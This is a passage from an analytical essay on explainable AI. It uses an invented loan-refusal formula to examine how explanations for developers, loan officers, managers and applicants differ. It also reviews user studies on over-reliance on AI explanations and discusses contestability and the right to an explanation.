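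The system itself can sometimes warn the operator. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) argue that systems should identify cases outside their "knowledge limits". A bird classifier, for example, should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple, and that a blurred picture of a bird is too poor to classify. The loan formula does not check for such cases. If the officer types the applicant's income as 40,000 instead of 40, the formula returns a score of 20,011 and the lender approves the loan. A simple check for impossible incomes would catch this error, but not a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence in an ordinary case, so the operator also needs test results.

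Decision-makers choose whether to adopt the system, and later whether to change or stop it. They need to know how well it performs on the organisation's own cases, with errors counted separately for different groups, and how it compares with simpler models and with staff working alone. Once the system is in use, they also need to know how often staff override it and how often someone corrects a record. They should agree in advance which results would lead them to change or stop it. The lender's managers could commit to lowering the cut-off if people just below it repay often enough to make lending to them profitable.

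Explanations of individual cases are mostly useless for this purpose, especially because a supplier can choose which ones to present. They become more useful when many are examined together: if one refusal in five depends on a missed payment that the applicant later disproves, the managers have found a fault in their data source.

Managers also need to know the history behind the data. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it leaves out social causes of patterns in the data, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often because of their residents' race. A manager deciding whether to use postcodes should know about redlining. Mentioning it in a refusal letter might help an applicant who suspects discrimination, but it would not help her check a missed payment.

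An affected person needs to know what information the organisation recorded about her, where it came from, whether it is correct, how it affected the decision, and what she can do now. She may be able to correct a record, ask for a review or change something before she applies again. She cannot learn any of this from the model's average accuracy or a description of its architecture.

Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for affected people and match most of the more technical methods to developers and auditors. Counterfactuals suit someone who wants to know what to change, but they assume the recorded facts are correct. Suppose the applicant earns 50 thousand but somebody typed 40. If she is told that a higher income would have been enough, she might look for a better-paid job. She could find the mistake at once if the explanation said "we recorded your income as 40 thousand".

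The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance warns organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. This is sensible advice for the first page of a letter to an applicant, but a lender could use it as an excuse to withhold even a four-term formula. An applicant who is an accountant or has an adviser could use the formula, so the lender should give it to anyone who asks.

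The lender might reply that the formula is a trade secret. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations together can reveal how a system works. The loan formula contains four unknown numbers besides the cut-off, so four applicants with suitably different figures could work it out by comparing their scores and the facts behind them. If the lender gives people that information, keeping the formula secret protects very little.

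Developers write the full record, which is the source of the explanations everyone else receives. Auditors need the model and the case files themselves, because the explanations are part of what they must check. Dhar and colleagues count advocacy groups among the auditors.

### One refusal, written four times

For the invented loan, suppose that the applicant supplied her income and debt repayments herself and that her previous bank reported the missed payment. The developer's version contains all the facts that the others will need:

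> The formula is score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 0.6 × debt ratio in per cent − 8 × missed payments, and we approve at 36 or more. Her inputs were 40, 35 and 1, so she scored 40 + 20 − 21 − 8 = 31. Her income and her repayments of 14,000 a year come from her application form. Her previous bank reported the missed payment. We have not confirmed it, and we don't track how often such reports are wrong. Nobody overrode the score. Our managers chose the weights and the cut-off by hand, and nobody has compared them with repayment records.

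The loan officer has to speak to the applicant and decide whether anything in the file needs checking:

> She scored 31 and needed 36. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 39. We have not confirmed with her previous bank that she missed it, so ask her about it first. If she disputes it, send the file for checking before you treat the refusal as final. The formula ignores her savings and job security. Nobody has tested it against repayments, so do not tell her that people with her score tend to default.

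The head of credit has little use for the details of one applicant, except where they point to a problem with the system:

> We refused an applicant who scored five points below our cut-off of 36. We would have approved her without one unconfirmed report from another bank, and we do not know how often such reports are wrong. We also do not know whether people just below the cut-off repay less often than people just above it. Until we find out, we cannot show that refusals like this one save us money. We need you to decide whether to test the cut-off and whether to keep using it in the meantime.

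The applicant's version starts with the result and the facts she can check:

> We have refused your loan because you scored 31 and we lend at 36 or more. We used three facts: your income of 40,000 a year, your debt repayments of 14,000 a year (35 per cent of your income), and one missed payment, which your previous bank reported. If any of these is wrong, you can call the number below, and a member of staff will look at the record and score you again. If they are all correct, any one of these changes would have been enough for us to lend: no missed payment, an income of 45,200 with the same repayments, or repayments of 10,600 a year with the same income. We have not tested how well our score predicts whether people repay. You can ask us for the full formula.

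Without the sentence about testing, the applicant will probably assume, wrongly, that the lender has evidence that people like her default. Many lenders would not want to print that sentence, and any that find it too embarrassing can carry out the test instead.

### When simplification becomes falsification

All three shorter versions leave things out. The applicant's version omits the weights, and the head of credit's omits nearly everything about the applicant. Phillips and colleagues accept such omissions, comparing them to the way a neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and her parents. They want explanations to be accurate but let the required level of detail vary with the audience. They give no rule for deciding when a missing detail makes an explanation false.

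A shorter version is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

1. Every fact in it follows from the fuller version.
2. It does not lead its reader to false predictions about the questions that reader is likely to ask.

The first condition excludes invented claims. "You are too high a risk for us" fails it, although it sounds like a mild summary of the refusal. The claim does not follow from the developer's version, where the developer admits that nobody has compared the score with repayments.

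The second condition is needed because a true sentence can still mislead. Compare two possible summaries for the applicant, both of which follow from the formula:

- "With no missed payment you would have got the loan, though a higher income or lower repayments could also have been enough."
- "Your debts took more points off your score than anything else."

| What she might ask | What the formula gives | What the missed-payment sentence suggests | What the debts sentence suggests |
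|---|---|---|---|
| What if my old bank withdraws the missed payment? | 39, approved | Approved | Probably still refused |
| What if I cut my repayments to 30 per cent of my income? | 34, refused | Possibly approved, so she needs to ask | Probably approved |

The sentence about the missed payment passes because, although it is incomplete, she can tell that it is and ask how far her repayments would have to fall. The sentence about her debts is true, but it fails because it would discourage her from checking the one record that might be wrong and encourage her to make a change that would not be enough.

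A more subtle failure comes from the usual counterfactual for her income, that 50 thousand would have been enough. It assumes that her debt ratio would stay at 35 per cent, but the ratio is a share of her income, so it falls when she earns more. If her repayments stay at 14,000 a year and her income is y thousand, her ratio is 1,400 / y per cent, and she reaches the cut-off when

40 + 0.5y − 0.6 × (1,400 / y) − 8 = 36

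This gives an income of about 45,200. "You would need an income of 50,000" correctly describes how the formula treats one input, but it overstates what she would need to earn to get the loan. If she believed it, she might turn down a job paying 46,000 that would have got her the loan. The applicant's version therefore gives the lower figure and states that her repayments stay the same.

The two conditions also explain why very short accounts are sometimes fine. Phillips and colleagues discuss the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the evidence for the warning. The omission will not lead someone deciding whether to take shelter to make a false prediction, but the alert would tell a meteorologist nothing about whether the warning system is too sensitive.

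The same explanation can inform one reader and mislead another. A developer who reads "The formula treats everyone the same" understands that the weights do not change from one application to the next. An applicant may conclude that the lender refuses people from different neighbourhoods at the same rate, which nobody has checked.

A draft ISO/IEC technical specification (2025) similarly defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. How well they match depends heavily on the choice of cases. The second lender's letter about income matched most past decisions but still misled people who asked what would happen if they earned more.

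Nobody can list every question a reader might ask, but a lender can approximate the test with little effort. It could show a draft letter to ten people who do not work there, ask them to predict the result in five altered cases, and compare their predictions with the formula's results. A conversation makes the second condition easier to meet, since an officer who hears a wrong prediction can correct it. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no explanation system that could ask its user questions. Chatbots can now do so, but their answers, like an officer's, need checking against the formula even when they are fluent.

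### From developer to officer to applicant

The four versions above all come directly from the facts of the case, but in practice people often pass on whatever they last heard. The ICO partly recognises this problem by listing staff who have to relay information to affected people as a separate audience.

| Who is speaking | What they say | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to officer | "Compared with the applicant we only just approved, her debt ratio lowered her score the most." | That the payment report is unconfirmed |
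| Officer to applicant | "Your debts were the main reason." | The comparison |
| Applicant to her partner | "If we pay off some of what we owe, they will lend to us." | How much they would have to pay off |

The applicant cuts her repayments to 30 per cent of her income, scores 34 and is refused again. Everyone who passed on the explanation was sincere and changed it only slightly, but she never learned that there was a bank record to check.

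Suppose an explanation has four important qualifications, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being kept in each retelling. The chance that all four remain after two retellings is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that people drop qualifications at random, which they probably don't. An officer who wants to end an awkward call has most reason to leave out the unconfirmed record and the missing test, the two facts that count against the lender.

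Official guidance can also contain errors. The ICO's guidance on explaining accuracy mistakenly gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of a measure an organisation might choose. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so raising it reduces false alarms, or false positives. In the Michigan test, the sepsis model had a precision of only 12 per cent. The hospital could probably have improved this by alerting staff only about the highest scores, but the model would then have missed even more patients with sepsis. A compliance officer who copied the ICO's phrase into a leaflet would tell patients the reverse of the truth, and most of them would have no way of noticing.

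The best protection is to write each version from the developer's record, never from another summary. The applicant should get hers in writing, so she doesn't have to rely on the officer's memory, with a reference number that an adviser can use to request the full record. An auditor can then check every sentence in a sample of letters against that record. This tests only the first condition. To test the second, the auditor would have to ask some recipients what they think would have changed the result.

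### How the published schemes compare

The ICO developed its six types of explanation with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It divides each type into process-based information, about how the organisation built and runs the system, and outcome-based information, about the particular decision. NIST sets out four principles: a system should give an explanation, the audience should understand the explanation, the explanation should be accurate, and the system should stay within its knowledge limits. Suresh and colleagues list seven objectives, such as improving a model or contesting a decision, and five tasks that help people achieve them.

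| What someone needs to know | ICO | NIST | Suresh and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: when to distrust an output | Safety and performance | Knowledge limits | Judging the reliability of a prediction | Included in operators' needs |
| Decision-maker: whether to adopt or stop the system | Partly, under safety and performance, fairness and impact | Not covered | Not covered, though checking compliance is close | No such group |
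| Affected person: what the organisation recorded about her | Data | Not covered | Understanding how one's data is used | Not listed separately |
| Affected person: what she can do | Responsibility and rationale | Not covered | Contesting a decision | Included in subjects' needs |

The ICO's scheme covers the most. Five of its six types of explanation are meant partly to help people challenge a decision, and the ICO asks organisations to tell people how long a review will take and what the reviewer will consider. The scheme's weakness is that its data, safety and impact explanations are also meant to reassure people. An organisation that sets out to reassure people will be tempted to leave out bad results, the results a manager most needs to see.

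NIST's principles work better as tests of an explanation than as a list of what to tell people. The second lender's letter meets the first two because it gives a reason that anyone can understand, but it fails the third because the reason is false. Phillips and colleagues also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a clear and honest account of the Robodebt calculation would have met the first three principles. Only the fourth might have stopped the scheme, and only if somebody had first found out that averaging fails for people with irregular earnings.

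Of these schemes, only the ICO's covers the decision to stop using a system, and only partially. This is understandable, since the schemes are about explanation and that decision depends mainly on validation. But an organisation could follow any of them carefully and never ask whether it should be using the system.

The ISO/IEC specification published in September 2025 has the longest list of roles. It sets out objectives under ten headings, from "AI user" and "AI auditor" to "AI subject" and "relevant authorities", and has a separate clause on the audience's "expertise profile". The March 2025 draft also distinguishes a *rationale*, the information on which a system bases its decisions, from a *justification*, grounds that would be sufficient for a decision whether or not they played any part in it. This is clearer than the ICO's treatment, which conflates the two. However, the draft allows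 an "explanation" to express either one, so an applicant who receives such an explanation still has to ask which one it expresses.

British guidance is about to change. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, is under review, and the ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still "forthcoming" in its *AdTech 3.0* (2026). According to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, a formal code is not expected to take effect until 2027. The draft guidance on automated decisions is for data protection officers, compliance staff and technical leads, and the ICO promises updated guidance for the public later (ICO, 2026). The public version will be a simplification, and the ICO could test it by asking some readers what they would expect to happen if they challenged a decision.

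## How people with different expertise use explanations

Before the ICO or a lender tests an explanation on readers, it has to decide what counts as success. Researchers have measured at least four different outcomes and often treat one as evidence of another.

### Four ways an explanation can succeed

*Satisfaction* means people like an explanation or find it useful. *Felt understanding* means they believe they understand the system. *Tested understanding* means they can correctly answer questions about the system, usually by predicting its output in a new case. *Better decisions* means they make fewer mistakes with the explanation than without it.

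| Outcome | What a researcher could ask the loan officer | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Was the explanation useful?" | A high rating |
| Felt understanding | "Do you understand how the formula works?" | A high rating |
| Tested understanding | "What would she score without the missed payment?" | The answer 39 |
| Better decisions | "Would you lend to this person?", over many files | Fewer mistakes than officers who had no explanation |

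Explanations can make an AI system's help seem more useful without improving people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people answer logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system. Among those who saw only the system's answer and how confident it was, 45 per cent rated the help as useful, compared with 63 per cent of those who also saw carefully written explanations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they got right, so the ratings alone would have been a misleading basis for recommending the explanations.

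The most important outcome depends on what the person has to do. The refused applicant mainly needs tested understanding, because she wants to know what the lender will decide if she applies again. The officer needs to make better decisions and, above all, to notice when the formula is wrong.

### Data scientists and AI students

Technical training does not seem to stop people from reading too much into an explanation. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that explanations can mislead data scientists into trusting a model too much when they are considering deploying it. Bansal and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence came from people's own ratings of trust, so it does not show how many bad models the data scientists would have deployed.

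*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. The first group was 96 students on a university AI course, and the second was 53 online workers who had never taken such a course and reported no knowledge of programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they commented on them. One gave reasons in ordinary English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will stand still"). The third displayed a list of unlabelled numbers.

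These numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants this, or which number belonged to which move. Even with labels, the numbers would not have shown why one move was better than another. Yet both groups placed unwarranted faith in them, and the AI students were more inclined to do so. This faith was evident in the reasons participants wrote, but when they ranked the robots by how confident they were in them, both groups put the robot that gave reasons significantly above the one that displayed numbers.

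This may happen because someone who has studied such programs knows that numbers like these *could* determine a robot's moves, and supplies the missing meaning herself. But the groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one consisted of students, who were not yet professionals, and the other of paid online workers. The experiment also measured only impressions, so it does not show which group could have predicted the robots' next moves more accurately.

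### Doctors with a biased model

Domain experts might do better, because they can compare an explanation with what they know about the case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

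According to a summary of the results by Patient Safety Learning (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. With the biased model, it was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and the explanations did not reduce this harm.

The 4.4-point gain is the difference between clinicians who had both predictions and explanations and clinicians who had neither, so it does not show what the explanations added. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes a smaller experiment that measured the two effects separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map.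 The last increase was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan each time, that increase amounts to 7 of 875 readings, and looking at the scans again might have been enough to produce it.

The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated saliency maps highly for understandability and trust. The survey did not measure their diagnoses. Together, these results suggest that doctors can find a map clear and trustworthy even when it does little to improve their decisions, although the two groups may have seen maps of different quality.

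Both experiments tested particular kinds of explanation, and Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, so participants couldn't examine the patient or order another test. The results therefore don't show that explanations can never help a doctor detect a bad model. In a statement from her university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Michigan Medicine), Jabbour says much work remains to develop better explanation tools.

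### Lay people with an open formula

A post-hoc explanation may hide a model's flaws, so perhaps people would catch more mistakes if they could see the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this with four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the loan formula, added up weighted inputs.

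In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups got a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its predictions and weights or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. All four versions of the model made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

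People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output, which was the test of understanding. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, although everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted their model's predictions.

Participants saw two unusual apartments last. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment used lower prices, in case unfamiliar New York prices had confused people, and the result was the same.

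Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the open model and the black box essentially disappeared. A later look at the first two experiments also supports this idea, because people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model and gave the least accurate prices. An officer with the loan formula in front of her could make a similar mistake if she checked the sum carefully but didn't notice that the missed payment is dated before the applicant opened the account.

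An open model may help someone who is inspecting it more than someone who is using it. That could explain why the apartment study seems to conflict with the pneumonia case, where reading the model's rules exposed a dangerous error about asthma. The pneumonia researchers were examining a whole model before anyone used it, and they knew enough medicine to recognise an absurd rule. The people pricing apartments had to judge one case after another, and most presumably had no special knowledge of property.

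### How persuasion can look like improvement

Many earlier studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI system gave explanations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all the studies they reviewed, the system alone would have been more accurate than people using it. In one study, people guessing someone's income category were right 65 per cent of the time alone and 73 per cent with the system and its explanations, but the system alone was right 75 per cent of the time.

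In such a study, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more obedient. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases. If explanations lead people to accept *u* more of its right answers and *v* more of its wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = a × u − (1 − a) × v

An explanation that only persuades makes people more likely to accept a system's right and wrong answers equally. If they accept 10 percentage points more of each, their accuracy rises by 6.8 points (8.4 − 1.6) when the system is right 84 per cent of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by 4 points when it is right 30 per cent of the time. Higher average accuracy therefore does not show that people have learned to tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers have to count how often people accept right answers and wrong answers separately.

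Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers for an experiment using tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Two tasks were to decide whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the third was the law school test. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument for the law school test.

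On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. People who saw the system's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights for the system's chosen answer reached 88 per cent, which is not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

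The averages concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school test, explaining the chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The second effect is *over-reliance*, accepting an output that one should have rejected. The researchers tried to reduce it by also presenting the case for the second-best answer whenever the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

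### Explanations written by language models

That experiment used RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards, and the apartment model was a simple formula. Newer language models can write explanations that answer a reader's likely questions in plain English, so the older results may not apply to them.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants seven charts produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME, on subjects that included credit risk and heart attacks. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. About half saw the explanations first. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

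| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both ratings rose for all seven charts, and they rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. The results held among the 75 participants who passed every attention check. This is good evidence that the explanations made people feel better informed. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict the models' outputs or recognise a wrong prediction, so some of the extra trust may have been misplaced.

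The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to end each explanation by describing how the chart helps users, and to mention any improvements in accuracy. In one example, about a circuit board with a suspected defect, participants read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after that without understanding the model any better. A statistical analysis linked most of the gain in trust to the gain in felt understanding, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary felt understanding independently or measure what people actually understood.

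Truss and colleagues also cite some evidence about decisions, a radiology study in which written explanations from language models improved diagnostic accuracy. They describe the comparison in one place as having no language model and in another as having the model's standard output. If there was no language model, the model's answer alone may have helped, rather than the explanation. The same uncertainty applies to Jabbour and colleagues' 4.4 points.

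### Comparing experts with novices

Few researchers have given experts and novices the same explanations. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Explaining AI Without Code*, using software that lets people build models without programming. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts each produced and interpreted three kinds of explanation, including one based on SHAP. At least 80 per cent of the participants completed each task. The novices rated the explanations more highly than the experts did, and the experts more often found them incomplete.

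Each group had ten people, so one person changing their answer moves that group's result by 10 percentage points. The difference in ratings had a p-value of 0.082, so a gap at least this large would appear about 8 per cent of the time if novices and experts in general felt the same. The trust questionnaire was also unreliable by the researchers' own standard. They conclude that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but every participant saw explanations, so nobody knows how confident they would have been without them. The study is useful for finding problems in the software, but it is too small to establish how experts and novices differ.

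Larger studies often omit information needed to compare them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies and found too little testing with the systems' intended users. They ask researchers to report participants' expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis. Most entries in their overview list only one of these or none, so a reader usually cannot tell whether, for example, a group of doctors also knew statistics.

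This may help to explain why some studies in the review found that domain experts accepted too many wrong recommendations, while others found that they did not. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people who know a domain well have less use for explanations of single cases, because they can often decide from the raw data, and that they care more about how the model works overall. If that is right, an experiment that gives doctors only case-by-case explanations could underestimate how much a different kind of explanation would help them.

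### Why people accept wrong answers

People take an explanation as a sign of competence. Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that even "placebic" explanations, which contain no actual reason, can lead people to trust an AI system. This habit makes some sense with human beings, because a loan officer who can give detailed reasons has at least read the file. But a language model can explain a wrong answer in as much detail as a right one, so a detailed explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right.

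In the law school test, Bansal and colleagues needed explanations for wrong answers, so they wrote a supporting argument for every option, in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants therefore read a reasonable-sounding argument whether the system was right or wrong, and could not tell which from the argument's style.

A second reason is the *illusion of understanding*, in which people feel they understand a system better than they do. Telling the applicant only that her debts took the most points off her score could have this effect. Because nothing in the sentence seems confusing, she has no reason to ask another question.

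Truss and colleagues cite research in which users often misread the size of an input's contribution, or mistook an explanation of one case for a description of the whole model. To measure the illusion of understanding, researchers would need to ask people how well they understand a model and then test them. The experiments on language-model explanations and on the robots recorded only people's impressions, so they cannot show how large the illusion was. They do suggest that training in AI does not prevent it, since the AI students were more inclined than the others to find meaning in unlabelled numbers.

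The third reason is that checking takes effort. Accepting an output without checking it can even be sensible, depending on three quantities: the chance *p* that the output is wrong and a check would reveal it, the loss *L* from acting on a wrong output, and the cost *c* of checking. A check is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose one refusal in 20 rests on a false record, and each such mistake costs the lender as much as 300 minutes of an officer's time. A check is then worth up to 15 minutes. If the officer has to spend 25 minutes on the phone to the applicant's old bank, she will save the lender money by not calling. If the explanation includes a link to the bank's record, and she can read it in 5 minutes, she should check every time. A list of weights does not reduce the cost of this check at all, however accurate it is. (The lender's loss also leaves out the harm to the applicant, who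 might well want the officer to make the longer call.)

More explanation can even mean more work, because someone has to read it. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people overloaded with information either accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it, and researchers do not yet know why they do one rather than the other.

### When explanations have helped

Explanations have worked better when the aim is to predict the model's output. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a short formula predicted its output more accurately than the other participants did. A refused applicant needs to make this kind of prediction, so the evidence is more encouraging for her than for the officer. It supports giving her a short list of facts and what would change the result, though the participants were estimating apartment prices for a small fee, not reading a letter about their own loan.

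For people who have to catch errors, the most promising explanations point to something they can quickly check. The message about unusual apartments did this, since anyone can see that three bathrooms are a lot for one bedroom. Truss and colleagues also cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. On a circuit board, a highlighted patch shows an inspector where to look, and she can see whether a component is missing. She does not have to trust the map, so it would be useful even if it were wrong about why the model rejected the board.

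The neurosurgeons gained little from a saliency map, possibly because a surgeon who looks at the highlighted part of a brain scan may still have to make the same difficult judgement. This explanation of the difference between the two experiments is plausible but untested, because they also used different people, images and models.

It also helps if people can recognise the system's mistakes. On the book reviews, unlike the other two tasks, explaining the chosen answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent in the cases where the system was wrong. Most people working alone had got those cases right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes early on and became more sceptical. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, an advantage few loan officers have. An officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds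 out whether the people she refused would have repaid.

Asking people for their own judgement first may also help. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people may have noticed the odd apartments while they had less to read. Something else could have caused the improvement, since this compares separate experiments.

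The lender could apply these results cheaply by changing what the officer sees on her screen. She could first read the applicant's file and enter her own view. The screen could then show the score of 31, with a note that the refusal depends on one unconfirmed missed payment and a link to the record. To find out whether this works, the lender could plant false records in some practice files and count how many the officers catch with and without the note.

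## What it takes to contest a decision

If the loan officer doesn't notice that the record wrongly lists a missed payment, the applicant may be the only other person who would recognise the error. But recognising it helps her only if someone at the lender will look at the record and can change the decision. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to have a decision reviewed and, if it is wrong, reversed.

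### Reversing a decision, or getting a better one next time

Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income 10,000 higher and the same debt ratio, or with no missed payment. The income figure offers her recourse, meaning a change she can make before she applies again, and it assumes that the refusal was right. But if the missed payment isn't hers, she has a ground for reversal, because her true score was 39 from the start and she has nothing to change. A lender that answers her complaint with advice about her income is asking her to make up for somebody else's missed payment.

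*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates both of these from the justification of the system as a whole.

| | Recourse | Contestability | Justification of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Her next application | The decision already made | Every decision the system makes |
| In the loan example | "Earn 10,000 more" | "The missed payment is not mine" | "People below 36 default too often" |
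| Who has to make the case | Nobody, because both sides accept the decision | The applicant | The lender and the developer |

A lender could have an excellent formula and still hold a false record about one applicant. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes the lender and applicant cooperate, while a challenge makes them opponents. The lender may lose trust or face a claim if the applicant finds a mistake, so it has a reason not to help her look.

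They define contestability as giving someone information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. This is narrower than being able to contest a decision in practice, since a lender could give an applicant perfect information and then ignore her demand. But they usefully distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A bank statement showing a payment on the due date should be enough to start a review, and a letter from the bank admitting that it confused her with another customer should be enough to reverse the refusal.

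### Is there a right to an explanation?

The applicant can't dispute the missed payment unless she knows that the lender counted one. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, builds a general argument on this kind of dependence:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their interests and values to those who decide about them, and to adapt their behaviour to the rules.
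2. The interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people do not choose to deal with.
3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten it.
4. To protect it, people need to know how the rules led to the decision and why the institution has those rules.
5. Institutions can provide this at a tolerable cost.

So people have a right to these explanations. The second step makes the argument stronger against a benefits agency than against a lender, because a refused borrower can usually try another bank. But that helps her little if every bank buys the same false record.

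Critics dispute the last two steps. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to one is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote summarise two other critics. Taylor doubts that explanations capture what made the difference to a decision, and prefers to assess a system's effects on society. Grote and Paulo think most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use explanations, and want independent institutions to establish that a system is safe, as they do in medicine.

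Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives give individuals no role. That seems right for mistakes about one person. An independent body could test the lender's formula on thousands of borrowers and never discover that one woman's missed payment belongs to somebody else. She could discover it herself if she were told only the facts on file and how they affected the result, and both are easy to provide. The critics have a better case against a duty to explain the inner workings of a complicated model to everyone it affects.

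### When an explanation looks absurd

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people in a second way, by revealing that a model's reasoning makes no sense. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give an example from a set of 1,000 German credit records. Their decision tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so the explanation seems to expose a fault. (The tree is an easy target. They let it grow without limit, and it was right in 68 per cent of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.)

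Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that an explanation only describes what a model does, and that people judge whether the model *should* do it by comparing the description with their intuition, usually without noticing that they are doing so.

Selbst and Barocas do not think this is enough. People often use machine learning because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, so a surprising pattern may be a mistake or a discovery. They recommend asking how and why the developers built the model, as well as how it behaves. For the German tree, an applicant who learned that nobody had limited its growth would have a better complaint than one who knew only that 38 more would have been enough.

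### Three meanings of "correct"

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a sound intuition usually isn't enough to overturn a decision. To show this, they distinguish the decision a lender makes from two decisions it ought to make by its own standards.

- The *normatively correct* decision depends on the fact the lender cares about. It approves the people who would repay and refuses the rest. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aims, which need not be morally good.
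- The *epistemically correct* decision depends on what the lender could ideally infer from the applicant's true details, x. It approves her if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the real chance that someone with those details repays and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The *actual* decision approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of that chance, and x̃ is what the lender has on file about her.

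Suppose the threshold is five in six, or about 83 per cent, and 90 of every 100 people with the applicant's true details repay. Refusing her is then epistemically incorrect. If she would have been one of the ten who default, the refusal is still normatively correct, though only by luck. Nobody can know whether she would default when the lender decides, so she will normally have to argue about the 90 per cent repayment rate.

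### An error somewhere nearby

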